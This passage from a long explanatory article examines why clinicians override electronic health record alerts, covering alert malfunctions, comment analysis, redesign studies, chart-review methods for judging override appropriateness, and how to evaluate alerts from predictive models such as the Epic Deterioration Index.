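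Doctors who accepted the alert did not always sign the resulting orders either. Accepting it only put the preselected orders in a basket to await the doctor's signature. Doctors signed only about a third of the blood tests in it and none of the specialist consultations. In four cases, a doctor appears to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient found an unfamiliar drug on the visit summary and wrote to the doctor, who removed it.

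### Malfunctions

An alert can also be wrong because the software doesn't work as intended. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States. In 14 cases, the design was sound but someone built the alert incorrectly, for example by entering the wrong age limit. In 11, the design left out something important. Ten arose because someone introduced a new code without updating the alert. If a laboratory changes the code for a thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", an alert that checks for the old code will keep appearing after the patient has had the test.

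Alerts can also conflict with each other. Al Wahsh and colleagues list shared triggers and overlapping workflows among the causes of malfunction. They define malfunction broadly, as any undesired output during a workflow, so an alert that works as designed but reaches the wrong nurse would count. Wright and colleagues' definition is closer to an engineer's idea of a fault, which makes malfunction easier to separate from poor fit.

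Malfunctions affect override logs in different ways. In 33 of Wright and colleagues' cases, the alert appeared when it should not have, which would tend to produce extra overrides. In 18, it failed to appear when it should have, so there was nothing to override. Another 14 alerts appeared at the right time but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. One of these prompted doctors to add sickle cell disease to a patient's problem list, but the reason listed for declining was that the patient did not have gestational diabetes, so the log would not show why doctors declined.

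Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of how often alerts fired revealed 17. Override reasons revealed only five, partly because few hospitals read them. One of Khan and Schnipper's participants said that the comment section was users' only way to report problems with an alert, and that most of the comments were "very angry."

Those angry comments can be useful. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, examined all 120 alert rules that had received at least ten typed comments at a Boston health system. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if it had fired even once against its own stated logic, and improvable if it did not use important information in the chart. Of the 120 rules, the reviewer rated 62 broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound.

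Three examples show how specific the comments could be:

- Doctors complained about a low-potassium warning for patients whose potassium was normal. The rule misread text such as "hemolyzed", which the laboratory enters when it can't use a blood sample. After a correction, the alert fell from 977 firings a week to 474.
- An alert recommended a beta blocker to patients already taking one, because the rule did not recognize carvedilol as a member of that class. One doctor's comment was "you are stupid".
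- An alert asked for blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used it only as eye drops. The rule worked as written but ignored how the patient took the drug.

Aaron and colleagues then tested whether software could find the faulty rules from the comments. They ranked the rules in three ways and counted how many of the top 20 were broken or improvable. A random ranking would find 12 or 13 on average. Ranking by the share of alerts that drew a comment found only eight. Ranking by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation found 16, and a trained text classifier found 17. The wording of comments was therefore a much better guide to whether an alert worked than how often users commented.

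Comments can reveal an alert that has been faulty since launch, which a check for sudden changes in firing would miss. But users have to be willing to write them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that users at two Saudi hospitals typed text for less than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless strings of letters. The Boston researchers also left out 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so their count of faulty rules is a minimum.

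Comment analysis would need some adjustment for predictive models. A changed laboratory code could corrupt a model's input as easily as a rule's, but the reviewer would have no stated rule to check the alert against. A hospital could still look for complaints that the model missed or misread something in the chart. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarize comments. This could help hospitals that receive too many comments to read.

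### Screening overridden alerts at Mayo Clinic

A hospital with 1,500 interruptive alerts can't investigate them all, so Al Wahsh and colleagues developed a three-step method to screen alerts, identify the problems and correct them. They first ranked Mayo's hospital alerts by number of overrides, leaving out drug-interaction and allergy warnings at order entry. They did this once across all hospitals, roles and departments, and once after narrowing the data to those with the most overrides. Both rankings led to the same alerts, but the second also indicated where to look for the cause.

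An existing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff then discussed why users overrode the leading alerts. Eight of the eleven most overridden alerts had stable numbers over the six months, with override rates of 86% to 99%. The panel attributed three of these eight alerts to poor design, one to overlapping workflows and four to regulatory requirements.

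The most frequent of the eight alerts reminded doctors to verify the drugs a patient took before admission. It fired 303,166 times, and users overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appeared when a doctor began before the pharmacist had finished, so the doctor could sensibly close it and wait. Another alert prompted nurses to complete blood transfusion records that they could not complete during the patient's stay.

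Regulatory alerts are harder to fix because the hospital may have to keep them even if nobody finds them useful. Roughly half of Mayo's interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose. A nurse may reasonably override such an alert and still leave the hospital with a legal problem.

The other three of the eleven alerts had risen sharply. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and it came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The rise began in April 2023, mostly at one site. It looked like a malfunction, but technical staff found no errors in the logic and no recent changes to the software. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned the cause from interviews. Mayo had just ended universal masking for Covid-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert was originally a surveillance tool for infection control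 administrators, but doctors and bedside nurses later began receiving it too. Nurses at that site, many of them new, considered the task outside their role.

The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection control administrators, without interrupting them. They don't report what happened to overrides or isolation precautions afterwards, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Their method also favors frequent alerts, so it could miss a rare alert that is always wrong.

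A strict cutoff would also miss problems. Khan and Schnipper describe a monthly review in Boston that usually considers alerts with an acceptance rate of 1% or less and retires at most two. None of Mayo's eight stable alerts would have qualified, because users acted on even the most overridden one 1.2% of the time.

### Redesigns as tests of poor fit

If poor fit causes overrides, moving the advice to a better point in the workflow should help more patients receive the right care. The University of Rochester Medical Center in New York tried this with a pop-up that prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible Covid-19. The alert appeared when staff opened a chart and was the hospital system's most frequent pop-up. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three changes the center made over about five months.

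| Date | Change | Effect on alerts | Symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | None | 8,206 a week | 23% |
| October 2022 | Added a "Not on Care Team" response | Rose | No clear change |
| February 2023 | Required two symptoms instead of one | Fell | 14% |
| March 2023 | Replaced the pop-up in acute care with an addition to the test order | Fell to 1,449 a week | 61% |

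The first change backfired because the new response closed the alert but didn't stop it from returning the next time the same person opened the chart. The second produced fewer alerts but also fewer precautions, which suggests that the unpopular pop-up had been prompting some doctors to act. A hospital that counted only alerts would have considered the second change a success.

The third change moved the advice to when a doctor ordered a Covid test. If the doctor marked the patient as symptomatic and nobody had yet ordered precautions, the software added them to the test order. Precautions had followed the test by an average of 20 minutes. After the change, they came about a minute before it. The pop-up remained in outpatient clinics, so it still appeared 1,449 times a week.

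The improvement fits the idea that the original alert came at the wrong time, but the software also began placing the precautions order automatically, so doctors had to do less to get it right. A passive reminder at the same moment, without the automatic order, might have had a much smaller effect. The study also had no comparison group, and Covid cases, vaccination and testing habits all changed while it ran. The abrupt improvement after the third change makes it less likely that these shifts fully explain the result.

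The Singapore results are harder to interpret. The typical monthly number of interruptive alerts fell from 297,178 in 2018 to 120,093 in 2021, while the share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%. Ng and colleagues counted any response as an action unless the user canceled the alert, dismissed it, or acknowledged it without doing anything.

Some of the rise may come from removing bad alerts, as in the earlier Mayo example. In 2018, nurses received the revised alerts 69,246 times a month and acted on almost none of them. By 2021, nurses received 183 a month and acted on 97.6% of them. Almost all of this change came from no longer sending nurses alerts they had no power to resolve.

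Removing alerts can't increase the number that staff acted on, so we can check whether removal explains the overall rise by comparing that number in 2018 and 2021. In 2021, staff acted on about 65,700 alerts a month. The published figures for 2018 contradict each other. Staff reportedly acted on 8% of all alerts, or about 23,800 a month, but also on 32.6% of the 241,308 alerts from the seven pop-ups that the hospital later revised, which would be about 78,700.

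If the 8% figure is right, staff acted on almost three times as many alerts after the changes, so removing bad alerts can't be the whole explanation. If the 32.6% figure is right, they acted on fewer, and removing bad alerts could explain the entire rise in the share. Even an increase in the number of alerts acted on would not show that staff had become more responsive, because the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360 over the same period and the extra actions may have come from new alerts.

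Ng and colleagues report that responses also improved for alerts they had not revised, and suggest that less noise made staff more attentive to the remaining alerts. However, most of the alerts in use in 2021 were new, so the difference between the two years is not good evidence of reduced fatigue.

Before-and-after studies can also overstate the benefit of revising a hospital's worst alerts, because some of those alerts will have had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. A hospital could avoid this by randomly assigning wards to the old or new version of an alert, much as the kidney disease trial did with doctors. It could also track a fixed set of unchanged alerts to see whether removing other alerts made clinicians more responsive.

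Removing alerts can also have drawbacks that a response log does not record. After the Singapore hospital removed its catheter alert, catheter infections rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days in intensive care, and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Neither rise was statistically significant, but the study was not designed to detect a modest increase in infections.

### Telling the explanations apart

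Fatigue, irrelevance, malfunction and poor fit can each produce a 90% override rate, but breaking that rate down should reveal a different pattern for each. The 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly advises managers to look at how alerts and responses are distributed across roles instead of relying on a single override rate. Ray and colleagues propose comparing types of alert, which works better alongside other breakdowns, such as by role.

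No single pattern is enough to identify the cause of overrides. The Mayo isolation alert rose suddenly, as it might in a malfunction, but the cause was a new policy and alerts sent to the wrong people. Nurses who override more than doctors may be tired or may lack the authority to act, and checking whether the same nurses follow alerts they can resolve would help distinguish the two. Time of day is the least tested comparison, and busy hours may produce more overrides whether the cause is fatigue or poor fit. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

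| Main cause | Across alert types | Across roles | By time of day | Since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | High even for types that are often warranted | Highest among people who see the most alerts | Higher late in a shift or after many alerts | Gradual rise, including for warranted alerts |
| Irrelevance | High only for types that are rarely warranted | Similar for roles that see similar patients | Little change | High from the start, unless patients or records change |
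| Malfunction | One alert far above others of its type | High for everyone who receives the faulty alert | Little change | High from the first day, or a sudden jump after a software or code change |
| Poor fit | High for alerts tied to one step in the work | High in one role or ward, lower where people can act | Peaks at busy steps, such as rounds or admissions, or during night cover | High from the start, or a sudden jump after a change in policy or staffing |

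## Telling appropriate overrides from careless ones

Breaking down an override rate by role, time and alert type can point to a likely cause, but it doesn't show whether clinicians made good decisions. To judge that, a hospital has to ask whether each override was appropriate, meaning right for the patient by stated clinical criteria, and whether it was careless, meaning the clinician didn't weigh the alert's content first. An override can be both, because a clinician can dismiss an alert without considering it and still make the right choice for the patient.

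The QT alert described earlier can produce all four combinations:

| | Doctor weighed the alert | Doctor did not weigh the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Override was right | Reads the warning, finds a normal ECG from this morning and a repeat booked for tomorrow, and continues | Closes the warning unread, but a colleague has already arranged the ECGs |
| Override was wrong | Reads the warning and continues because the patient took both drugs last year, but misses a new low potassium result that raises the risk | Closes the warning unread, and nobody orders an ECG |

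If doctors read the alert but miss the potassium result, the hospital could display that result in the alert. If they close the alert without reading it, adding text won't help, and the hospital would do better to remove unwarranted alerts or change when they appear.

When most alerts are irrelevant, even careless overrides are usually appropriate. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers judged 354 of 382 alerts irrelevant, so a physician who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately 92.7% of the time. Park and colleagues found that the real physicians did so 92.4% of the time. They followed 13 relevant alerts, but they also followed some irrelevant ones. A high rate of appropriate responses is therefore not evidence that clinicians read their alerts.

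Patients' charts are the main evidence on whether an override was appropriate. Stated reasons, interviews and how long the alert stayed open give some evidence of whether the clinician considered it, though all three can be misleading.

### How chart review works

Allison McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University developed a framework for reviewing alerts, which Park and colleagues later adapted. McCoy's team tested it on drug warnings for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *A System to Monitor and Improve Medication Safety* describes what appears to be the same alert system, in which some warnings stayed on screen as passive text and others interrupted the provider at the end of an ordering session.

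A review should sample accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have evaluated only overrides. Those studies can't show when clinicians accept bad advice, and they have no accepted alerts to compare the overrides with.

The sample also has to match the question. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where physicians overrode 4.2 million alerts. In a pilot review of 92 alerts, 59% of overrides were appropriate. The researchers calculated that a sample of 307 would be enough to estimate such a percentage to within about 5.5 percentage points.

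In the main review, 79.5% of overrides were appropriate. But the researchers sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so duplicate-drug alerts made up only 12% of the sample, though they were about 80% of the hospitals' alerts. Weighting each type by its share of overrides raises the figure to about 87%. The pilot's figure was much lower, at 59%, perhaps because the researchers used the pilot to develop their criteria, which then changed.

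Reviewers need explicit criteria so that they judge similar cases the same way. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* accepted a provider's promise to monitor a patient only if the provider ordered the right test within a set time, such as three days for methotrexate or three weeks for a clotting test. A claim that the patient had already tolerated two drugs together counted only if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and after five half-lives a regularly taken drug has nearly reached its steady level.

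Two reviewers then judge each case independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The Vanderbilt results show why correcting for chance agreement matters. According to HealthExec's news report on the *JAMIA* paper, the reviewers agreed on 78% of responses and eventually judged 17% inappropriate. Two people who each labeled 17% of responses inappropriate at random would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Kappa is then about 0.22, which fits the researchers' description of the agreement as "fair". The reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts themselves, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.53, or "moderate".

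Park and colleagues found kappas, which measure agreement between reviewers, of 0.47 for alerts and 0.28 for responses, while the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reported 0.79 to 0.97. High agreement shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong. If the rule is that any override involving a dangerous drug pair is inappropriate, two reviewers will rarely disagree, but both may ignore good reasons for prescribing the drugs together.

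### Separate verdicts on the alert and the response

The Vanderbilt reviewers judged separately whether each alert should have appeared and whether the provider responded appropriately, taking into account how urgently a response was needed. They judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate to display. Providers initially overrode 400 alerts. Only 96 alerts were inappropriate, so at least 304 of the overridden alerts were appropriate. The reviewers judged only 82 responses inappropriate, so at least 222 of the overrides of appropriate alerts were acceptable.

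Many of those providers probably acted later. They changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. They had overridden all but 87 of the alerts, so at least 141 of these changes followed an override. A reviewer who recorded only that a good alert was overridden would have counted these cases as failures.

Studies also define an appropriate alert differently. In the Saudi study, an alert was appropriate if it fired as its rule specified, and 80% did. Park and colleagues used a stricter standard that comes much closer to measuring whether an alert was warranted, and only 7.3% of alerts met it. The Saudi figure mainly measures whether the software worked as designed, so a hospital that treated it as the share of warranted alerts would greatly overestimate how many alerts its physicians should follow.

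### Results by type of alert

Nanji and colleagues carried out two of the larger reviews of overrides. In outpatient care, providers overrode about half of all alerts, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, providers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. These averages conceal large differences between types of alert:

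| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

Providers were almost always right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, so the hospital could make those alerts more selective with little risk. It should investigate the kidney alerts first, because providers were almost always wrong to override them.

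Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The highest figure is for allergy alerts among one group of outpatients. The lowest comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate. Most of those 85 involved a temporary dip in kidney function. The 25 most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of these alerts, compared with 78.9% for the other prescribers, but their overrides were only slightly less likely to be appropriate. A prescriber's override rate was therefore a poor guide to whether their overrides were appropriate.

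Another hospital's kidney alerts produced nearly the opposite result. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that users of a newly introduced record system overrode every one of them. Reviewers examined 300 alerts that suggested a different dose and 300 that advised against a drug:

| Type of kidney alert | Alerts that were appropriate | Overrides that were appropriate |
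|---|---|---|
| Change the dose | 12.5% | 90.5% |
| Avoid the drug | 29.6% | 76.5% |

Most of these overrides were appropriate because the alerts were wrong. A program that overrode every alert would have had the same results as the hospital's clinicians, so the 90.5% is not evidence that anyone considered the alerts before overriding them.

Dose limits can also fit patients poorly. *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, summarized on PSNet, a US government patient safety site, covers intensive care alerts about doses above a set maximum. Almost 90% of the overrides were appropriate, and insulin was the drug involved most often.

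### Disputed criteria and hindsight

Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate (338 of 496), compared with only 12% in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study. The two studies seem to have used the same set of alerts, since both cover outpatient practices in the Boston area from 2009 to 2011 and both report that providers overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts.

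Different criteria are a more likely explanation for the gap than different samples, because *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled only the providers who overrode most often, which should have lowered its figure if anything. In that study, a panel first judged each override by the published evidence on how dangerous the drug combination was. A pharmacist then checked the charts for the 338 overrides the panel judged appropriate and found that the provider had carried out the intended action in 214. Requiring overrides to meet both standards lowers the appropriate share from 68.2% to 43%.

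The panel's view of acceptable risk also affected the result. It rejected 45 overrides because the drugs could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. Another panel might have accepted that risk in patients who had been warned about it, which would have raised the initial figure to 77%.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) applied a stricter rule in intensive care. An interaction override was inappropriate if it exposed the patient to the harm described in the alert, however rare that harm was. All 15 interaction overrides in the study were inappropriate by this rule. Most involved QT prolongation, and the researchers acknowledged that doctors may have considered the alerts inaccurate because staff monitor intensive care patients so closely. That reasoning has some merit, since the alert would normally recommend an ECG.

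Those 15 cases are the source of the 0% at the bottom of the published range for interaction alerts. They are also an unusual group, because the researchers chose only overrides for which the doctor had selected "inaccurate warning". In what appear to be the same intensive care units, a wider sample found that 82% of interaction overrides were appropriate. (The top of the range is also doubtful. The review's text gives 95%, but the highest figure for interaction alerts in its table is 84%.)

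Hindsight can distort these judgments too. Suppose a doctor overrides an alert about two QT-prolonging drugs after checking that the patient's ECG and potassium level are normal. Two days later the patient's potassium drops and a dangerous heart rhythm follows. A reviewer who reads the whole chart may call the override a mistake, although it was reasonable on the evidence the doctor had. The reviewer might also be too lenient with a doctor who checked nothing but whose patient stayed well.

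A hospital can reduce this problem by giving reviewers only the information available when the alert appeared. They should decide whether the alert was warranted before they learn how the doctor responded. A second group can then check later entries to see whether the doctor carried out any promised monitoring and whether the patient came to harm.

Charts also leave out much of what doctors know. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers gave "other" as their reason for 80 overrides, with no explanation. Reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. An unexplained override may therefore still be justified. But the provider may never have thought of the reason the reviewer found, so the chart can show that an override was appropriate without showing that the provider thought it through.

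### Harm after overrides

Wong, Amato and colleagues followed patients in six intensive care units to find out whether inappropriate overrides led to harm. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's affiliated hospitals, reports that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with adverse drug events, either definite (a drug injured the patient) or potential (the event could have caused an injury).

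The sixfold difference may partly reflect how the terms were defined. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* generally classed an override as inappropriate if the alert was relevant and accurate and the patient could have been harmed. If Wong, Amato and colleagues used similar criteria, many inappropriate overrides would have counted as potential events almost automatically. Comparing only definite events would be more convincing. Even then, the sickest patients may have had both more questionable prescriptions and more injuries, and following the alerts might not have prevented those injuries.

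Even with a sixfold difference, appropriate overrides can precede much of the harm if they are common enough. For example, if four in five overrides were appropriate, 40% of the events would follow appropriate ones.

Definite injuries seem to be rare. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of overrides were appropriate and harmless, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events in their sample. These events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven events are too few to estimate precisely how much more likely.

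Studies of harm don't show whether clinicians were careless. A patient can be injured even after a doctor weighs an alert and makes a defensible decision, and most alerts that go unread lead to no harm.

### What stated reasons reveal

Override reasons may reveal little about what the clinician was thinking. At the two Saudi hospitals, physicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.4%, an option that only repeats that the physician overrode the alert. About four in five log entries therefore contained no explanation. Physicians typed few comments, and most of those were meaningless characters.

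Some of the more specific reasons can't be right either. Physicians chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they must have given this reason for at least 19,510 alerts of other types. Some may have thought of a duplicate drug as a kind of interaction, but others probably clicked whatever would close the window.

Reasons that describe an action are easier to check. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared them with patients' charts:

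| Stated reason | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

The 121 cases exclude 97 "will monitor" overrides that the panel had already rejected because of the drugs involved. Across all override reasons, staff physicians carried out the intended action in about 47% of cases, compared with 75% for other providers, even though they were more experienced.

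When a provider overrides an alert with a promise to monitor the patient and then doesn't, that is a problem for the patient, but it doesn't prove that the provider ignored the alert. The provider may have meant to order the test and forgotten. A hospital could make forgetting less likely by letting providers order the test from the alert window. The order would also be better evidence of what they intended.

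Rarely chosen reasons may be more informative, because clinicians don't pick them by default. In the intensive care study, doctors could override an alert without explanation or choose one of six reasons. Only 22 of 493 providers ever chose "inaccurate warning", which accounted for 268 of 26,501 overrides. The researchers reviewed the 93 "inaccurate warning" overrides that concerned doses, allergies or interactions and found 61 (66%) appropriate.

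Some of these overrides were responses to errors in patients' allergy records. One patient's serious reaction to seafood had been recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Doctors called 48 allergy alerts inaccurate, but staff corrected the allergy record after only one of them. The other incorrect records could keep producing false alerts.

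Different hospitals also word the same reason differently, which makes their logs hard to compare. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, suggest standard terms in a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The terms cover 28 categories in six groups:

- The advice does not apply to the patient.
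- It arrives in an unsuitable context.
- The user disagrees because of problems with the evidence.
- The user is concerned about the effect on the patient's health.
- The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is inconvenient or not feasible.

These groups would help a hospital separate overrides caused by irrelevant alerts from those caused by poor workflow fit. Menus such as the one in the kidney disease trial did not allow this. But Boxwala and colleagues tested the wording with only four experts and a working group, and they recommend pilot tests in several health systems. Even with standard terms, a hurried clinician can choose the first item on the list.

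### Using past doses to identify false allergy alerts

Reviewing the chart behind every alert takes too long, so researchers have looked for data that could replace some of a reviewer's work. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) tried this with 101,492 allergy alerts from a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Providers had overridden 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved related drugs.

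For each alert, the researchers searched the hospital's records for earlier doses of the drug the provider was ordering. In 70% of cases, the patient had received it before, and in 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded. If the patient took that later dose safely, a new warning is probably false. The researchers concluded that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

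The lower figure is safer because the remaining 18% of alerts concerned patients who had received the drug only before someone recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Even the 52% is uncertain, because the records show that staff gave the drug but not that the patient tolerated it. Before suppressing any alerts, a hospital would need to check a sample of charts for reactions after doses given once the allergy was on record.

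If providers had been picking out the false alerts, they should have overridden alerts more often when the patient had received the drug before. They accepted 1.0% of those alerts and 1.2% of the others. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but too small to matter in practice. The providers may have been overriding automatically, as the researchers suggest. Most alerts in both groups may also have been unwarranted, in which case even careful providers would have overridden nearly all of them.

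### Comparing responses to warranted and unwarranted alerts

A better test is to compare clinicians' override rates for alerts that reviewers judged warranted and for those they judged unwarranted. Clinicians who weigh the content of alerts should override a smaller share of the warranted ones. If the rates are equal, they aren't responding to the content. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the clinician who dismissed alerts at random overrode 80% of each kind.

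Suppose a hospital reviews 230 alerts from each of two wards, and 46 in each sample are warranted:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts overridden (of 46) | 32 (70%) | 40 (87%) |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden (of 184) | 166 (90%) | 158 (86%) |
| Overall override rate | 86% | 86% |
| Share of overrides that were of unwarranted alerts | 84% | 80% |
| Difference between the two override rates | 21 points | −1 point |
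| 95% confidence interval | 7 to 35 points | −12 to 10 points |

The wards have the same override rate and almost the same share of justified overrides, assuming an override is justified only when the alert is unwarranted. But only doctors on ward A respond differently to warranted and unwarranted alerts. Ward A still has a problem, since its doctors override 70% of the warranted alerts.

The number of alerts the hospital has to review depends on how large a difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

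N = 7.85 × [W(1 − W) ÷ s + U(1 − U) ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ (U − W)²

Here W is the expected override rate for warranted alerts, U is the expected rate for unwarranted alerts, and s is the warranted share. If W is 70%, U is 90% and s is 20%, the terms in square brackets are 1.05 and 0.1125. Multiplying their sum by 7.85 and dividing by 0.04 gives about 230 alerts. The table also gives results for a warranted share of 7.3%, as in the Seoul sample:

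| Override rates (unwarranted, warranted) | Alerts to review if 20% are warranted | Alerts to review if 7.3% are warranted |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50% | 70 | 170 |
| 90%, 70% | 230 | 580 |
| 90%, 80% | 720 | 1,790 |

Most of the work goes into finding enough warranted alerts. A hospital can reduce that work by oversampling alert types that are often warranted, as long as it compares the two override rates within each type. Otherwise, a difference between the rates could just mean that doctors take one type more seriously than another.

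These numbers make the test impractical for most individual clinicians. The median provider at Duke saw 12 of that study's alerts a month and would have taken about 19 months to see 230. The test is better suited to a ward, a professional group or a single frequent alert. It could also apply to a risk score if reviewers can decide which of its alerts were warranted.

The definition of an override still matters. Physicians in the Seoul sample overrode relevant and irrelevant alerts at clearly different rates only when repeated orders counted as overrides. Even then, the 42-point difference is imprecise because there were so few relevant alerts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 61 points.

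Reviewers' errors usually shrink the measured difference in override rates between warranted and unwarranted alerts. Suppose 73 of 1,000 alerts are warranted, and doctors override 50% of these and 96% of the rest. If reviewers wrongly label 5% of the unwarranted alerts as warranted, they add 46 alerts to the warranted group, and the measured difference falls from 46 percentage points to 28. A hospital that finds little or no difference should check how well its reviewers agreed before concluding that its doctors don't read alerts.

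A large difference doesn't prove that doctors read the alerts either. A doctor who knows the patient well might cancel a dangerous order a minute later even without an alert, but someone reading the log would attribute the cancellation to the alert. A silent comparison group, like the one in the kidney disease trial, would show how often doctors change such orders anyway.

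## Overrides of alerts from predictive and language models

A reviewer can usually tell from the chart whether a patient was taking both drugs when a drug-interaction alert appeared. An alert from a predictive model is harder to check because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet, such as sepsis or a cardiac arrest. Treatment after the alert can prevent the event, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

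### Judging a forecast after treatment

To judge whether an alert was correct, hospitals first have to decide how long to wait for the predicted event. If a model flags a patient at 9:00 and the patient's heart stops at 23:00, the alert was false under a 12-hour window and true under a 24-hour one. A long window makes a model look more accurate, but it also counts alerts as true when the event had little to do with the patient's condition at the time of the alert.

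According to The Hospitalist, the Epic Deterioration Index predicts the risk that a hospital patient will die, have a cardiopulmonary arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside in an emergency). *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested alerts based on this score in 9,938 patients at Stanford University Hospital. Nurses and physicians had an agreed way of working together when an alert fired.

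The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only patients above the threshold set off alerts. The alerts and the teamwork around them reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, an intensive care transfer or an arrest by 10.4 percentage points. If 30% of patients just above the threshold would have had one of these events without the alerts, 19.6% would have had one with them. A hospital that judged the alerts by how often these events followed would conclude that the model had become less accurate, even though there were fewer events because staff had acted on its warnings.

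The same problem can distort a comparison of answered and ignored alerts. Suppose staff answer 500 of 1,000 alerts and ignore the other 500 at random, and that answering an alert prevents a third of the events:

| | Answered | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 500 |
| Patients who would deteriorate without treatment | 150 | 150 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 150 |
| Alerts that look correct afterwards | 20% | 30% |

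Staff chose at random which alerts to ignore, but they seem to have ignored the more accurate ones. If a hospital calls an alert warranted only when the patient deteriorated, staff ignored 150 of 250 warranted alerts (60%) and 350 of 750 unwarranted ones (47%), so they would appear to be worse than chance at picking out the important alerts.

One solution is the review described earlier, in which reviewers see only what was known when the alert appeared. Another is to run the software on a group of patients without showing anyone its alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four hospital units that included such a group. Researchers can use these silent alerts to measure how often the predicted event follows under usual care. In this study, however, they did not assign patients to the groups at random.

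Clinicians may also recognize the danger before the model flags it. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial of a warning score based on what nurses write in the record. Nurses tend to check and chart more often when a patient worries them, so the score can partly measure concern that staff already have. Dismissing the alert does no harm if the nurse does so because the doctor is already on the way.

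Finally, a risk score can trigger repeated alerts about the same patient. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a system that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when it is too high, then silences pages about that patient for six hours. A patient who stays above the threshold for 24 hours has 72 high scores but triggers only four pages. If the team visits after the first page, makes a plan and doesn't respond to the other three, it has ignored 75% of the pages. Without the silencing rule, it would have ignored almost 99%, even though in both cases it responded to the only page that contained new information.

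### Sepsis alerts

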